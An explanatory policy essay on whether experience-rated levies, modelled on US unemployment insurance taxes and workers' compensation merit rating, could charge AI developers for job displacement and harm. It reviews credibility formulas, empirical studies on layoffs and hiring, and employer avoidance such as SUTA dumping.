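# Experience-rated levies on AI developers for job displacement and harm

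## What experience rating is and how it sets a price

Experience rating sets a firm's insurance premium or tax rate according to its own past claims, layoffs or incidents. An American employer that has laid off many workers pays a higher unemployment insurance tax than one that has laid off few. A factory with many injuries pays more for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers people hurt on the job. Darling (2024), in *Creating a More Dynamic Unemployment Insurance System*, compares experience rating to car insurance, where the insurer pays for repairs after a crash and then raises the driver's premium.

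Legislators could charge AI developers in the same way. A developer would pay a levy that rose when its models caused harm or when employers used them to replace workers, and fell as its record improved. No government appears to have such a levy in force, so evidence on whether it would make developers take more care has to come from charges on employers, who differ from AI developers in important ways.

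### Four ways to charge for an oil spill

Economist Steven Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) uses the example of an oil tanker. With numbers made up for illustration, each voyage carries a one in 1,000 chance of a spill that would cost local fishermen $10 million, so the expected harm is $10,000 a voyage. A pilot boat to guide the tanker into port costs $2,000 and halves the chance of a spill. The boat is worth hiring because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but an owner who pays nothing for spills will not hire it.

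The fishermen's loss is an externality, a cost of the owner's business that falls on others. The owner internalizes that cost once the law makes the owner bear it. One way to do this is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist A. C. Pigou, in which the government charges the owner for the harm it expects the business to cause.

Insurance can undo the effect. If the owner has to pay for spills but buys a policy that covers them at a fixed premium, the insurer bears the loss and the owner again has little reason to hire the boat. Taking less care because someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use against it, including deductibles, monitoring, safety conditions and premiums based on each customer's risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company and writes with frontier AI developers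 in mind.

The form of the charge matters as much as its size. A flat tax of $10,000 a voyage would stop voyages that are worth less than that to the owner. It would not give the owner a reason to hire the pilot boat, because the tax is the same with or without it. In Shavell's model, where the state cannot observe precautions, firms that pay only a tax on their activity take no precautions.

A rate based on predicted risk works better if an inspector can see the precaution. The inspector checks the hull, the sonar and the booking for the pilot boat, and charges $5,000 instead of $10,000. Factory insurers called this schedule rating. *The Experience Rating Plan as Applied to Workmen's Compensation Risks* (Kormes, 1934) describes a system of credits and charges for the physical condition of a plant, which its designers meant to encourage owners to install safety devices. However, the owner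 gets no credit for a precaution that isn't on the schedule.

When an insurer bases a firm's rate on its record, it doesn't need to know which precaution worked. It counts the firm's spills over the past few years, so anything that prevents spills eventually lowers the bill. But the rate adjusts slowly and depends partly on luck. A careful owner who has one spill pays more for years, while a careless owner may avoid an increase because no spill happens to occur.

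Under liability, the most direct of these charges, the owner pays the fishermen after each spill. A court only has to measure the harm that happened, not estimate the risk of a voyage. But Shavell points out that victims do not always sue. If the fishermen sue after only three spills in ten, the boat saves the owner $1,500 in expected damages and costs $2,000, so the owner leaves it in port. An owner with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, so the boat saves that owner only $500 in expected damages, even if the fishermen always sue. An owner with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof.

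Shavell proposes holding injurers fully liable when victims sue and taxing them for the expected harm that doesn't lead to a suit. If the fishermen sued after half of all spills, the owner would hire the boat and also pay a tax of $2,500 a voyage, half of the remaining $5,000 of expected harm. A levy on AI developers could likewise supplement lawsuits by covering the harm they miss.

### The credibility formula

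Very few insurers would price a firm on its own record alone, because a short record is mostly luck. They start from the class rate, the average rate for firms of the same kind, and move it part of the way towards the firm's own results. The actuarial textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is:

premium = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class rate, with Z = n / (n + k)

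Z is the credibility weight, the share of the premium that depends on the firm's own record. It runs from 0 to 1. Here n is the number of years of data, and k measures how noisy the record is.

Suppose that firms in a class cost their insurer $100,000 a year on average, that one firm has cost $200,000 a year, and that k is 3. After one year of data Z is 1/4, and the firm pays $125,000. After nine years Z is 9/12, and it pays $175,000. The same firm would pay far less extra if k were 30:

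| Years of data | Z if k = 3 | Premium if k = 3 | Z if k = 30 | Premium if k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | $125,000 | 0.03 | $103,200 |
| 3 | 0.50 | $150,000 | 0.09 | $109,100 |
| 9 | 0.75 | $175,000 | 0.23 | $123,100 |

The value of k is the year-to-year variance of a single firm's results, averaged over all firms, divided by the variance between firms' true long-run averages. If firms in a class are nearly identical, k is large and a firm's record gets little weight, because a bad year is probably bad luck. If their long-run averages differ widely, k is small, so the record gets more weight.

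One of the textbook's exercises gives a k of exactly 3. Claims arrive at random, following a Poisson distribution, and the firms' true rates are spread evenly between zero and two claims a year. The average yearly variance is then 1 and the variance between firms is 1/3. If claims were ten times rarer, with true rates between zero and 0.2 a year, the firms would differ as much as before in relative terms, but k would rise to 30 solely because of the rarity.

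Albert Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating*, from the 1910s, derived a formula of the same form for workers' compensation, with the expected number of accidents in place of years. A large machine shop therefore reaches a high credibility weight quickly, while a small one may never reach it. Whitney also thought the method was unsuitable for fire insurance, because fires are so rare that one building's history is weak evidence of its risk.

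Small employers' records from those years look much as one would expect from the formula. Joseph Woodward, in *The Experience Rating of Workmen's Compensation Risks*, reproduced Wisconsin figures for 2,195 policies. Insurers had no losses on 1,738 of them, while 113 policies produced more than half of all losses. Woodward also quoted an estimate that a Massachusetts plant with ten employees should have one death in 120 years. If that death falls in this year's record, the insurer has learned almost nothing about the plant.

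The committee that drew up the workers' compensation plan used one formula for deaths and permanent total disabilities and another for all lesser injuries, as Michelbacher explains in *The Practice of Experience Rating*. Many small injuries are better evidence about a workplace than one death that costs the same amount, and the committee did not want to punish a firm heavily for an accident that was a fluke for that firm.

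### The same weight sets the incentive

Z is also the share of an extra loss that the firm ends up paying, leaving interest aside. Suppose Z is 0.5 and the look-back period is three years, meaning that the insurer counts losses from the past three years. One extra dollar of loss raises the firm's three-year average by 33 cents, and half of that, about 17 cents, goes into the premium. The dollar stays in the record for three years, so the firm pays about 17 cents three times, or 50 cents in all.

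If the premium covers the whole harm from spills, the pilot boat saves the tanker owner Z times $5,000 a voyage. The boat costs $2,000, so the owner hires it only if Z is above 0.4. Three years of data are enough if k is 3. If k is 30, the same data give the owner a saving of only about $450, so the owner doesn't hire the boat, even though it is just as useful to the fishermen.

Whoever designs such a charge must therefore choose between fairness and incentive when records are noisy. Setting Z higher than the formula gives would restore the reason to take care, but firms would then pay for bad luck. This conflict arises because the formula is built for forecasting. Actuaries choose Z to minimize the average squared error in predicting a firm's losses, and the calculation does not account for how much care the firm will take in response. According to the textbook, however, actuaries sometimes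 use their own judgment to set k, choosing a low value for a premium that responds quickly and a high value for a stable one.

A longer look-back period provides more data and so justifies a higher Z, but it helps less than one might hope because it spreads the firm's repayments over more years. With nine years of data and a k of 3, the firm repays 75 cents of each extra dollar in nine instalments of about 8 cents. If it discounts the future at 20 percent a year, as a start-up short of cash might, those instalments are worth 34 cents today, compared with 35 cents for the three instalments of 17 cents under a three-year look-back. A firm that closes or is no longer liable for the charge never pays the remaining instalments.

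### From factory accidents to layoffs

Experience rating spread through American workers' compensation in the 1910s, often under the name merit rating. The Massachusetts plan of 1916, which Woodward describes, adjusted a firm's rate according to its loss ratio, the insurer's losses on the firm divided by the firm's premium. The rate stayed the same if the ratio was between 45 and 65 percent. It rose by 1 percent for each point above 65, up to a maximum increase of 30 percent, and firms with ratios below 45 percent got a discount. Safety was one of several motives for experience rating. Employers with few accidents were demanding lower rates, and Woodward complained that competing insurers had used experience rating as a pretext for favoring particular customers.

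The economist John Commons applied the idea to unemployment. *The Finance of Unemployment Compensation and its Consequence for the Labor Market* (Guo and Johnston, 2020) recounts that Commons and colleagues who shared his views credited merit rating with a fall in workplace injuries and expected it to reduce layoffs too. Commons offered to draft an unemployment insurance bill for any state willing to include experience rating. Wisconsin passed the country's first such law in 1932, and two of Commons's protégés then helped develop the federal Social Security Act of 1935.

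Guo and Johnston write that they found no mention of experience rating in the text of that Act. The Act did not require states to adopt experience rating, and several began with uniform rates. But sections 909 and 910, in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Act of 1935* (1935), made it attractive. From 1938 an employer with a payroll of $1 million owed a federal tax of $30,000 and could subtract what it paid into its state's unemployment fund, up to $27,000. If the state's top rate was 2.7 percent but the state charged this employer only 1 percent, or $10,000, the employer could still subtract the full $27,000, as if it had paid the top rate. For states that pooled all contributions in one fund, Congress required the lower rate to rest on at least three years of "compensation experience". By 1945 all but six states had variable rates.

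### Three conditions for the charge to work

An experience-rated levy can make firms more careful only if they control the events it charges for, someone can count those events, and the charge is large enough to matter.

Commons's critics pressed hardest on whether employers can control layoffs. According to Guo and Johnston, the Princeton economists Richard Lester and Charles Kidd argued in 1939 that accidents arise from conditions inside a plant, whereas layoffs come mostly from outside forces such as new technology, business cycles and changing tastes. A firm that cannot prevent the event it is charged for can only pay or find some other way to avoid the charge, and Lester and Kidd expected employers to avoid it by hiring fewer people. With AI, control is divided between the developer, which decides how to train a model and what safeguards to give it, and the deploying employer, the company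 that uses the model in its own work and decides whom to lay off.

Workers' injury claims are easy to count when they come with a doctor's note. AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm) are harder to count, and displacement (the loss of a job, of hours or of a job opening because AI does the work) is perhaps harder still. Someone has to establish that AI was the cause and whose AI it was. The count also has to be high enough to be informative. Under an older American method for setting Z, also in the textbook, a firm's record gets full weight only at about 1,537 claims, if the aim is for the claim count to fall within 5 percent of the expected number 95 percent of the time. A record of fifteen claims would get a weight of about 0.1.

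A charge can look severe and still leave a firm with a small share of the cost. Darling, who wants the United States to stop requiring experience rating in unemployment insurance, cites a Labor Department estimate that, under certain assumptions, the average employer pays 29 percent of the benefits for each additional worker it lays off. Other employers or the state's fund cover the rest.

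## Unemployment insurance taxes in the United States and their effect on layoffs

The US unemployment insurance tax is the closest existing equivalent to an experience-rated levy on job loss. Guo and Johnston write that no other country sets the rate separately for each employer. Canada, Germany and Japan, for example, charge a uniform payroll tax. Economists have had some eighty years to study whether the US tax prevents layoffs, and the evidence is mixed. The evidence that it reduces hiring is somewhat stronger.

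### From a benefit claim to a tax rate

When a laid-off worker claims benefits, the state pays about half of the worker's former earnings, up to a weekly maximum, for as long as six months in normal times. It charges those payments to the former employer's account. Once a year the state uses the account to set the employer's tax rate.

The employer pays that rate only on taxable wages, the part of each worker's yearly earnings below a limit called the taxable wage base. Maryland's base in 2018 was $8,500, so an employer there paid tax on only the first $8,500 of a $45,000 salary. A new employer has no record yet and pays a standard rate, typically 2.7 percent, for two or three years.

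Nineteen states, by Guo and Johnston's count, use the benefit-ratio formula:

benefit ratio = benefits charged over the past three years / taxable wages over the past three years

tax rate = minimum rate + slope × benefit ratio, up to a maximum rate

Some of these states look back as far as five years. The slope is usually close to 1. With a slope of exactly 1, an employer whose former workers drew benefits worth 2 percent of its taxable wages pays a tax rate 2 percentage points above the minimum, which is enough to cover those benefits.

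Another 29 states use the reserve-ratio formula:

reserve ratio = (all taxes ever paid − all benefits ever charged) / average yearly taxable wages over the past three years

Under this system, a higher ratio of reserves to taxable wages earns an employer a lower tax rate. Suppose a California employer has ten workers, taxable wages of $70,000 a year and a reserve of $7,350, or 10.5 percent of those wages. Its rate on the state's 2018 schedule is 3.6 percent. It lays off one worker, who draws $5,771 in benefits, the state average for that year. Leaving aside any new taxes the employer pays in, the reserve falls to $1,579, or 2.3 percent, and the rate rises to 5.4 percent. The increase adds $1,260 to the employer's tax the next year, about 22 percent of the benefits. A second layoff pushes the reserve below zero and raises the rate to the maximum of 6.2 percent, which adds another $560. Because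 the rate can go no higher, a third layoff adds nothing to the next year's tax.

The formulas differ mainly in how long a layoff stays on the employer's record. In a benefit-ratio state, the charge disappears after three to five years, whether or not the employer has repaid it. In a reserve-ratio state, it stays until the employer repays it, but the state charges no interest on a negative balance, so an employer that repays slowly in effect has an interest-free loan.

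### What one layoff costs, and what the fifth costs

Suppose a Maryland employer with ten workers lays one off and hires a replacement. The laid-off worker draws $6,474 in benefits, the Maryland average in 2018. The employer's taxable wages are $8,500 per worker each year, or $255,000 for ten workers over three years, so its benefit ratio rises by 2.54 percentage points. If its tax rate rises by the same amount, the employer pays an extra $216 per worker in the next year, or $2,160 in total, which is about 33 percent of the benefits.

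But the charge stays in the formula for three years, so if nothing else changes, the employer pays about $2,160 three times and repays the whole cost. The Labor Department's average of 29 percent, which Darling cites as the employer's share, comes from one-year calculations of this kind, so it understates what many employers eventually pay. Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1994 that construction companies in Washington State paid $1.10 in tax for each dollar of benefits.

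Employers escape much of the cost when they lay off many workers at once, because the maximum rate limits the bill. For the Maryland employer, the limit works out at about $559 per employee:

| Layoffs | Extra tax per employee next year | Extra tax in total | Benefits drawn | Share repaid next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $216 | $2,160 | $6,474 | 33% |
| 2 | $432 | $4,320 | $12,948 | 33% |
| 3 | $559 | $5,590 | $19,422 | 29% |
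| 4 | $559 | $5,590 | $25,896 | 22% |
| 5 | $559 | $5,590 | $32,370 | 17% |
| 9 | $559 | $5,590 | $58,266 | 10% |

The third layoff raises the employer's tax rate to the maximum, so further layoffs add nothing to its tax for that year.

The table also assumes that the employer fills the empty jobs. If it instead automates five of its ten jobs and lays off the workers who did them, it pays the extra $559 a year on only the five who remain. That comes to $2,795, less than 9 percent of the benefits. After three years at the maximum rate, it has repaid about a quarter of the benefits, while the employer that laid off one worker and hired another has repaid all of them. The formula therefore recovers the smallest share of benefits from employers that make large, permanent cuts, which a levy on AI displacement would be meant to discourage.

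### Why Oregon can charge six times as much as California

The most an employer can pay per worker in a year is the maximum rate times the taxable wage base. Duggan, Johnston and Guo (2022), in *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer*, compare two neighboring states. California's maximum rate was 6.2 percent on a base of $7,000, so the most an employer could pay was $434 per worker. Oregon's maximum rate was lower, at 5.4 percent, but its base was $47,700, so an employer there could pay up to $2,576 per worker.

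A high maximum tax rate can be misleading when it applies to a low wage base. Tennessee's maximum was 10 percent in 2019, according to Guo and Johnston's table of state rules, but on a $7,000 base that came to only $700 a worker. Washington's maximum of 5.4 percent on a $49,800 base came to about $2,690.

Congress last raised the minimum taxable wage base in 1983, to $7,000, and several states have never set theirs higher. The tax applied to 97.8 percent of covered earnings in 1938 but about 20 percent in 2018. Inflation and wage growth caused much of this decline, weakening the charge without a repeal of experience rating.

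A low base also affects who bears the tax. Most workers earn more than the base, so the tax is close to a fixed fee per person. An employer in a state with a $10,000 base pays three times as much tax on three part-time workers earning $10,000 each as on one full-time worker earning $30,000.

Duggan and colleagues estimate how much a typical employer's tax rises after it lays off 10 percent of its staff. They assume that 32 percent of the laid-off workers claim benefits, for 16 weeks each, which are both national averages. Under those assumptions, the layoff adds an average of $89 per worker to the next year's tax. The low take-up matters a lot in comparing this estimate with the Maryland calculation, which assumed that every laid-off worker would claim.

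Average yearly earnings in the data were about $52,000, so cutting a tenth of the staff saves about $5,200 a year for each worker the employer started with. The next year's $89 charge is less than 2 percent of that saving. Even if the employer pays it for three years, the total is about 5 percent of one year's saving. Such a charge probably wouldn't stop many layoffs that an employer had a strong reason to make, though it might change a close decision.

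### The early studies of temporary layoffs

The first modern research looked at employers facing a close decision about whether to lay workers off. A factory with few orders can send its workers home for two months, let unemployment insurance pay half their wages, and then call them back. If the factory repays only part of those benefits, other employers subsidize the layoff. Martin Feldstein modeled this argument in 1976. In 1978 he tested it with data and attributed about half of temporary-layoff unemployment to the subsidy. Temporary layoffs made up about half of all unemployment at the time, as Duggan and colleagues note, so the estimate implied that incomplete experience rating caused roughly a quarter of American unemployment.

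Later estimates were lower. Robert Topel found in 1983 that the subsidy raised temporary-layoff unemployment by 30 percent. David Card and Phillip Levine reported in 1994 that industries with stronger experience rating had fewer temporary layoffs, particularly in recession years, and smaller seasonal swings.

Anderson and Meyer (2000) studied Washington State, which charged every employer the same rate until 1985, when federal rules pushed it to adopt experience rating. They found that worker turnover fell after the change, and that when taxes rose for a whole industry, workers bore much of the cost through lower wages. Johnston (2017), in *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand*, objects that two things changed at once, since employers got individual rates and many also got a different level of tax. Employers also had three years to adjust, because Congress had passed the law in 1982,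 whereas they normally learn their new rate about a month before it applies.

These studies are fairly good evidence that employers use fewer temporary layoffs when they have to pay for them. But temporary layoffs were only 5 percent of the layoffs in the 2003 to 2012 Florida records that Johnston examined. Someone who loses a job to software will probably not be called back in two months, and we can learn little from seasonal shutdowns about whether a similar charge would have saved that job.

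### Did the tax save jobs in the Great Recession?

Duggan and colleagues studied total employment in 79 industries across 45 states and Washington, D.C., from 2001 to 2019. They asked whether employers who faced larger tax increases for layoffs cut fewer jobs in a slump.

To measure the slump in, say, Ohio's furniture industry, they took the change in furniture employment in the rest of the country. That change is unlikely to be the result of Ohio's tax rules. They then estimated an equation that, without its controls for state, industry and time, looks like this:

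change in employment = a × shock + b × tax cost + c × (tax cost × shock)

Here "tax cost" is the one-year marginal tax cost of a 10 percent layoff, in hundreds of dollars per worker. The coefficient of interest is c. A negative c means that a shock changes employment less where layoffs are more expensive.

In the estimate that ignored the tax, a 1 percent national shock to an industry changed a state's employment in that industry by 0.958 percent. Each $100 of tax cost reduced this response by about 0.099 percentage points (c ≈ −0.099), so the average tax cost of $89 reduced it by 0.09 points, or about 9 percent. The reduction was 11 percent for negative shocks alone, and the tax had no detectable effect on growth when shocks were positive.

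The 11 percent in the abstract is thus the figure for downturns, while the 9 percent in the text covers all shocks. The abstract of the published version, Duggan, Guo and Johnston (2023), keeps the 11 percent and states that experience rating preserved "nearly a million jobs" in the Great Recession.

That last number is rounded up generously from 852,000 jobs, the working paper's estimate for 2008. Duggan and colleagues calculated it by multiplying 146 million civilian workers by their coefficient for negative shocks (0.122), the average tax cost in hundreds of dollars (0.87) and the average industry shock (5.5 percent). The same method gives 231,000 jobs for the 2001 recession. But the 146 million includes self-employed people, who have no employer to lay them off.

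The effect differed sharply between industries. In the quarter of industries with the highest tax rates, which include construction and temporary staffing, employers cut jobs in a slump regardless of the tax. In the remaining industries, the reduction was 0.15 percentage points, more than 50% larger than the overall estimate. This difference makes sense because employers that lay people off every winter may already be paying close to the state's maximum rate, and some of them have little choice about layoffs.

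### Florida employers who ignored the penalty

Andrew Johnston, who co-wrote that study, had earlier looked for the same deterrent in individual employers' records and had not found it. His data covered all of Florida's roughly 890,000 employers from 2003 to 2012. Florida caps the tax rate at 5.4 percent, so an employer just below the cap pays more tax after a layoff, while a nearly identical employer already at the cap does not. Among employers with very similar histories, laying off 5 percent of staff raised the tax rate by zero to 1.8 percentage points.

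The employers facing larger penalties laid off just as many people. The estimates ruled out a fall in layoffs of more than about 2 percent for each extra point of tax, whereas ordinary estimates of how employers respond to labor costs had implied a fall of 6.6 percent. Johnston repeated the test at a large step in Missouri's tax schedule, and again with industries across all states from 1986 to 2013, and found no deterrent effect in either test. The published version, Johnston (2021), also reports no effect of tax increases on layoffs.

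Johnston's explanation is that employers in trouble run out of cash. In one numerical example, a firm with 25 workers sees the price of its product fall by half and can cover its costs only by cutting down to 20. A tax bill next year, however large, cannot prevent those cuts, because without them the firm would not survive to pay it. Guo and Johnston found in the Florida data that employers cut jobs mainly in the quarters when the tax was due, which suggests that they respond to the bill when it arrives and give it little thought beforehand.

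The findings conflict less than they seem to. Florida employers near the maximum rate have recently laid off many people, and Duggan and colleagues also found no deterrent in industries where layoffs are common. Florida's low wage base also keeps the penalty small, at no more than $126 per employee in Johnston's main test. The test across states is harder to reconcile with the later study because the two overlap substantially but reach opposite conclusions.

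During the pandemic, 26 states waived all charges to employers for COVID-related layoffs, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that studies tax policy. A note from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Unintended Consequences of Coronavirus-Related Unemployment Insurance Tax Laws* (2020), concluded that the waivers appear to have increased layoffs. This fits the view that the tax deters some layoffs. But the note appeared in April 2020, weeks into the shutdowns, and states that expected the worst job losses may also have been the most likely to grant a waiver.

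These studies suggest that the tax modestly deters layoffs by employers that are normally stable and have the cash to keep people on. An employer replacing staff with AI might well fit that description, because it could be profitable and making the cuts by choice. But no study in this literature has tested that case, and the wage savings from a permanent cut would usually far exceed the tax.

### The effect on hiring

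After a layoff, an employer pays its higher tax rate on all its workers, including new hires. Johnston used Florida's maximum rate to measure how this affects hiring. An employer's tax rate rises with its benefit ratio until it reaches the maximum of 5.4 percent. If the tax discourages hiring, hiring should fall as employers approach that point and fall less steeply beyond it. Economists call this a regression kink design because they test whether the slope of hiring changes where the slope of the tax does.

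According to Johnston's 2017 draft, an extra percentage point of tax, or $70 per employee per year, reduced an employer's yearly hiring by 2.8 percent and its employment by 1.5 percent. Wages didn't change, and employers were no more likely to close. The effect was larger during the recession and in industries with little cash.

This is a strong reaction to a small charge. It implies that a 1 percent rise in labor costs cuts employment by about 4 percent, while most studies find about 0.5 percent. Anderson and Meyer's Washington results, which range from 0.7 to 3.9 depending on the comparison, are also high. Johnston ran 450 placebo tests at other points of the Florida schedule, and only one showed a larger fall in hiring than the real test, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The employers near the maximum rate were already struggling, though, and a healthy company might react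 much less. In Missouri, where the bend is at the minimum rate and affects stable employers, the response was about a quarter as strong.

In *Payroll Tax Incidence* (2023), Audrey Guo studied a different set of tax increases, which states made after the Great Recession. Guo found that employment growth fell at the most exposed employers, mainly because they hired fewer people, and that they passed very little of the cost on to workers' earnings. Young and low-paid workers lost the most. In another study, which Duggan and colleagues summarize, Guo found that during downturns, companies with plants in several states were more likely to close manufacturing plants in the states with higher unemployment insurance taxes. The Florida employers Johnston studied couldn't shift work to another state as easily, which may be why they showed no such effect.

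The timing of the tax increases makes their effects worse. Layoffs rise in a recession, states recalculate rates the next year, and the average tax bill peaks about two years after unemployment does. It rose from $281 per employee in 2009 to $486 in 2012, just as employers might have started hiring again. Johnston estimates that these increases account for 12 percent of the unemployment that followed the recession. The American Economic Association's *The unemployment insurance tax hangover* (2021) gives this as an upper figure ("as much as 12 percent") and warns that differences between states make it difficult to generalize from Florida. The estimate also assumes that workers whom one employer didn't hire failed to find jobs with another.

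Roughly 14 million Americans were unemployed in 2010 and 2011, so 12 percent of them would be about 1.7 million people, about twice the 852,000 jobs that Duggan and colleagues credit to the tax in 2008. Both numbers are extrapolated from local estimates to the whole country, so I wouldn't subtract one from the other. Given their sizes, though, the loss of hiring could plausibly cancel the gain from fewer layoffs.

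Experience rating may also change whom employers hire. Lester and Kidd, the Princeton critics of the 1930s, predicted that employers would avoid anyone they might later have to let go. They expected the labor market to split into people who always worked and people who never did, with the second group gradually losing their skills. The underlying flaw, as Duggan and colleagues describe it, is that the tax makes employers pay for the public cost of a layoff but gives them no credit for the public benefit of a hire.

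Darling tested the prediction by comparing Washington, which adopted experience rating in 1985, with Oregon, which already had it. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 had moved together in the two states, but in 1986 it rose by 3.5 percentage points in Washington and stayed flat in Oregon. Using workers aged 25 to 34 as a further comparison, Darling estimates that the change raised youth unemployment by 2.5 percentage points over five years. The result is suggestive, but it depends on one state, and anything else that hurt young workers in Washington in 1986 could have produced the same pattern. The gap had nearly closed by 1989.

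### Whether to abolish experience rating

Darling, writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, D.C., accepts that experience rating reduces layoffs but argues that reducing layoffs is the wrong goal. Darling agrees with Lester and Kidd that most layoffs have causes outside the firm, and adds that workers who change jobs often end up in more productive ones. In Darling's view, the harm of a layoff is mostly the lost income, which better benefits could replace. Darling would let states finance those benefits with a flat payroll tax, perhaps 2 percent of all earnings.

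In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation opposes special taxes on AI and instead recommends reducing or ending experience rating, because it makes employers wary of "risky" hires such as people changing careers. If AI eliminates whole occupations, many job seekers will be changing careers, and a charge that saved some jobs by making employers cautious could leave them worse off.

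Defenders of experience rating argue that layoffs cost the public money and that someone has to pay. Under a flat tax, an employer that dismisses half its staff every year pays the same rate as one that never dismisses anybody. Guo and Johnston report that early advocates asked why a school should have to pay for layoffs in manufacturing. Experience rating also discourages employers and workers from treating unemployment benefits as a paid vacation at everyone else's expense, and it gives employers a reason to flag ineligible claims. But it also gives them a reason to contest valid ones. In *Race, Ethnicity, and Nonpayment of Unemployment Insurance*, Lachowska and Woodbury (2026) found that the chance of a dispute in Washington State depended strongly on the employer.

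The fairness argument for the tax seems stronger to me than the deterrence argument, because it holds even if the tax deters no layoffs.

A state that had emptied its unemployment insurance fund in a recession would still have to refill it if experience rating were abolished. A flat tax would spread the cost over all employers instead of concentrating it on those short of cash.

In some states, much of the cost of unemployment benefits is already spread across all employers. When a state borrows from the federal government to pay benefits and doesn't repay in time, every employer in the state pays a higher federal tax. California's fund owed nearly $21 billion in November 2025, according to Melhorn (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, and employers there pay $126 per employee in federal unemployment tax in 2026, regardless of how often they lay people off.

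Several proposals would reform the system while keeping experience rating. Darling reports that the Tax Policy Center suggests a tax credit for hiring people at high risk of layoff, such as workers without a college degree. *Alternative Methods of Experience Rating Unemployment Insurance Employer Taxes* (Miller and Pavosevich, 2019) proposes basing tax rates on employment instead of benefit claims. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2024) recommends a similar change and raising the taxable wage base to $46,800, more than six times its current level.

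*The Revenue and Distributional Impacts of Unemployment Insurance Reform* (Duggan, Gruber and Guo, 2025) uses records of California employers and their workers to estimate who would pay if the state raised its taxable wage base. A higher base alone would refill the fund and leave fewer employers permanently subsidized by the rest, but taxes would rise by the largest percentage for the employers with the fewest layoffs. Those employers would fare better if the state also lowered its minimum tax rate and raised its maximum, because more of the new revenue would then come from the employers that lay off the most people.

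## How employers avoid unemployment insurance charges

An employer can lower its unemployment insurance tax rate without reducing layoffs. It can move its payroll to a company with few past claims, dispute former workers' claims for benefits, or arrange for another firm to be the official employer. Some of this is fraud, but much of it is lawful, and the system's designers intended employers to use their right to dispute claims.

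When an employer avoids unemployment insurance charges, other employers eventually pay them. In *Evaluation of State Implementation of Section 303(K), SSA*, a study for the Labor Department, Coffey, Vroman and colleagues estimate that states typically cannot charge 30 to 40 percent of benefits back to the employer responsible. That share includes avoided charges, benefits beyond what the maximum tax rate recovers, and benefits for people whose employers have closed.

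### Moving workers to a company with a clean record

Suppose a roofing company has 200 workers in a state that taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's yearly pay. Years of layoffs have pushed the company to the maximum rate of 6 percent, so it pays $120,000 a year. The owner registers a second company, moves two office workers to its payroll and pays the new-employer rate of 2.7 percent on their wages. Neither is laid off, and after three years the state gives the second company its minimum rate of 0.5 percent. In January the owner moves the other 198 workers to that payroll. Their work and their boss stay the same, but the yearly tax on all 200 workers falls to $10,000.

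The charges for the old layoffs stay with the first company, which no longer pays wages. New layoffs will raise the second company's rate, so the owner needs a third company ready by then. One state agency told Coffey and colleagues that it used to see owners move their payroll each year through a series of companies with names like ABC I, ABC II and ABC III, leaving the charges with the previous company.

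Officials call this SUTA dumping, after the state unemployment tax acts. In another version, someone starting a business with high turnover buys a small firm that has rarely laid anyone off and takes over its low rate.

Robert Cramer of the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, testified in *Unemployment Insurance* (2003) that 14 states had found specific cases of the practice in the previous three years, with losses of more than $120 million. An undercover agent posing as the owner of a construction company phoned four consulting firms, and three were willing to help. One consultant called the method "kind of a shell game" but said it was legal, which was probably true in many places, since 21 states had no law specifically against it.

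Some states estimated much larger losses. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group, lists estimates from before the federal ban took effect: $100 million in California in 2003, $60 million to $90 million a year in Michigan, and over $40 million in Colorado (NELP 2015). These estimates can only be rough, because the states had failed to detect most of the avoidance. One state told Coffey and colleagues that 25 employer accounts had cost its fund $75 million in 2004. To replace the money, the state charged every employer an extra $9 for each worker who earned more than $9,000.

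### What the 2004 act changed

Congress responded with the *SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004*, which required every state to change its law so that when a business moves between two companies with substantially the same ownership, management or control, its layoff record moves too. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Labor treats the workforce as part of the business, so the rule applies even if only the workers move. The roofing company's second firm would therefore inherit the bad record and lose its low rate.

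The act also stops a buyer who was not already an employer from keeping a firm's low rate if the buyer acquired the firm mainly to get that rate. States had to create penalties for people who knowingly break these rules or advise others to, and set up a way to detect transfers.

Detecting avoidance depends on tracking individual workers. Employers already report each worker's wages every quarter, so a state can search for groups of workers who leave one employer's account and appear together in another. North Carolina developed software that runs this search and shows the tax rates of both accounts, and 44 states adopted it. But the data were two quarters old, and states couldn't easily follow payroll across state lines.

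Between July 2005 and September 2006, states identified 7,425 possible cases, investigated 1,640 and found 787 violations. They billed the employers $102.3 million and collected $52.5 million. They collected about $250,000 per full-time position, roughly four times what the position cost.

Nearly all the violations (775) involved companies under common control. States found only 12 cases of someone buying a company for its low tax rate, although these were far larger, averaging $1.7 million compared with $105,000 for the common-control cases. The rule on common control is easier to enforce because the state doesn't have to prove why the owner moved the workers, whereas with a purchase it has to show that the buyer wanted the low rate. Purchases also take longer to discover, so the count may be low partly because the laws were so new.

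Penalties made up only about 1 percent of the amount billed. To impose one, a state had to prove that the employer knowingly broke the rules, and employers could usually offer another business reason for reorganizing. An employer that got caught therefore paid little more than the tax it already owed, which is a weak deterrent if many others are never caught. California asked Congress to stop states from crediting penalties to the employer's own reserve account, where the money counts towards a lower tax rate.

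Of the 53 agencies that run unemployment insurance (those of the states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands), 51 were satisfied with the act, and one reported that the practice had disappeared from its state. But Coffey and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge whether the act had worked, since 16 agencies had not yet investigated a case. The $102.3 million covers only what investigators found, so it is not comparable with the earlier estimates of losses. The simplest version of the scheme has probably become much harder, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony from the officials responsible for stopping it.

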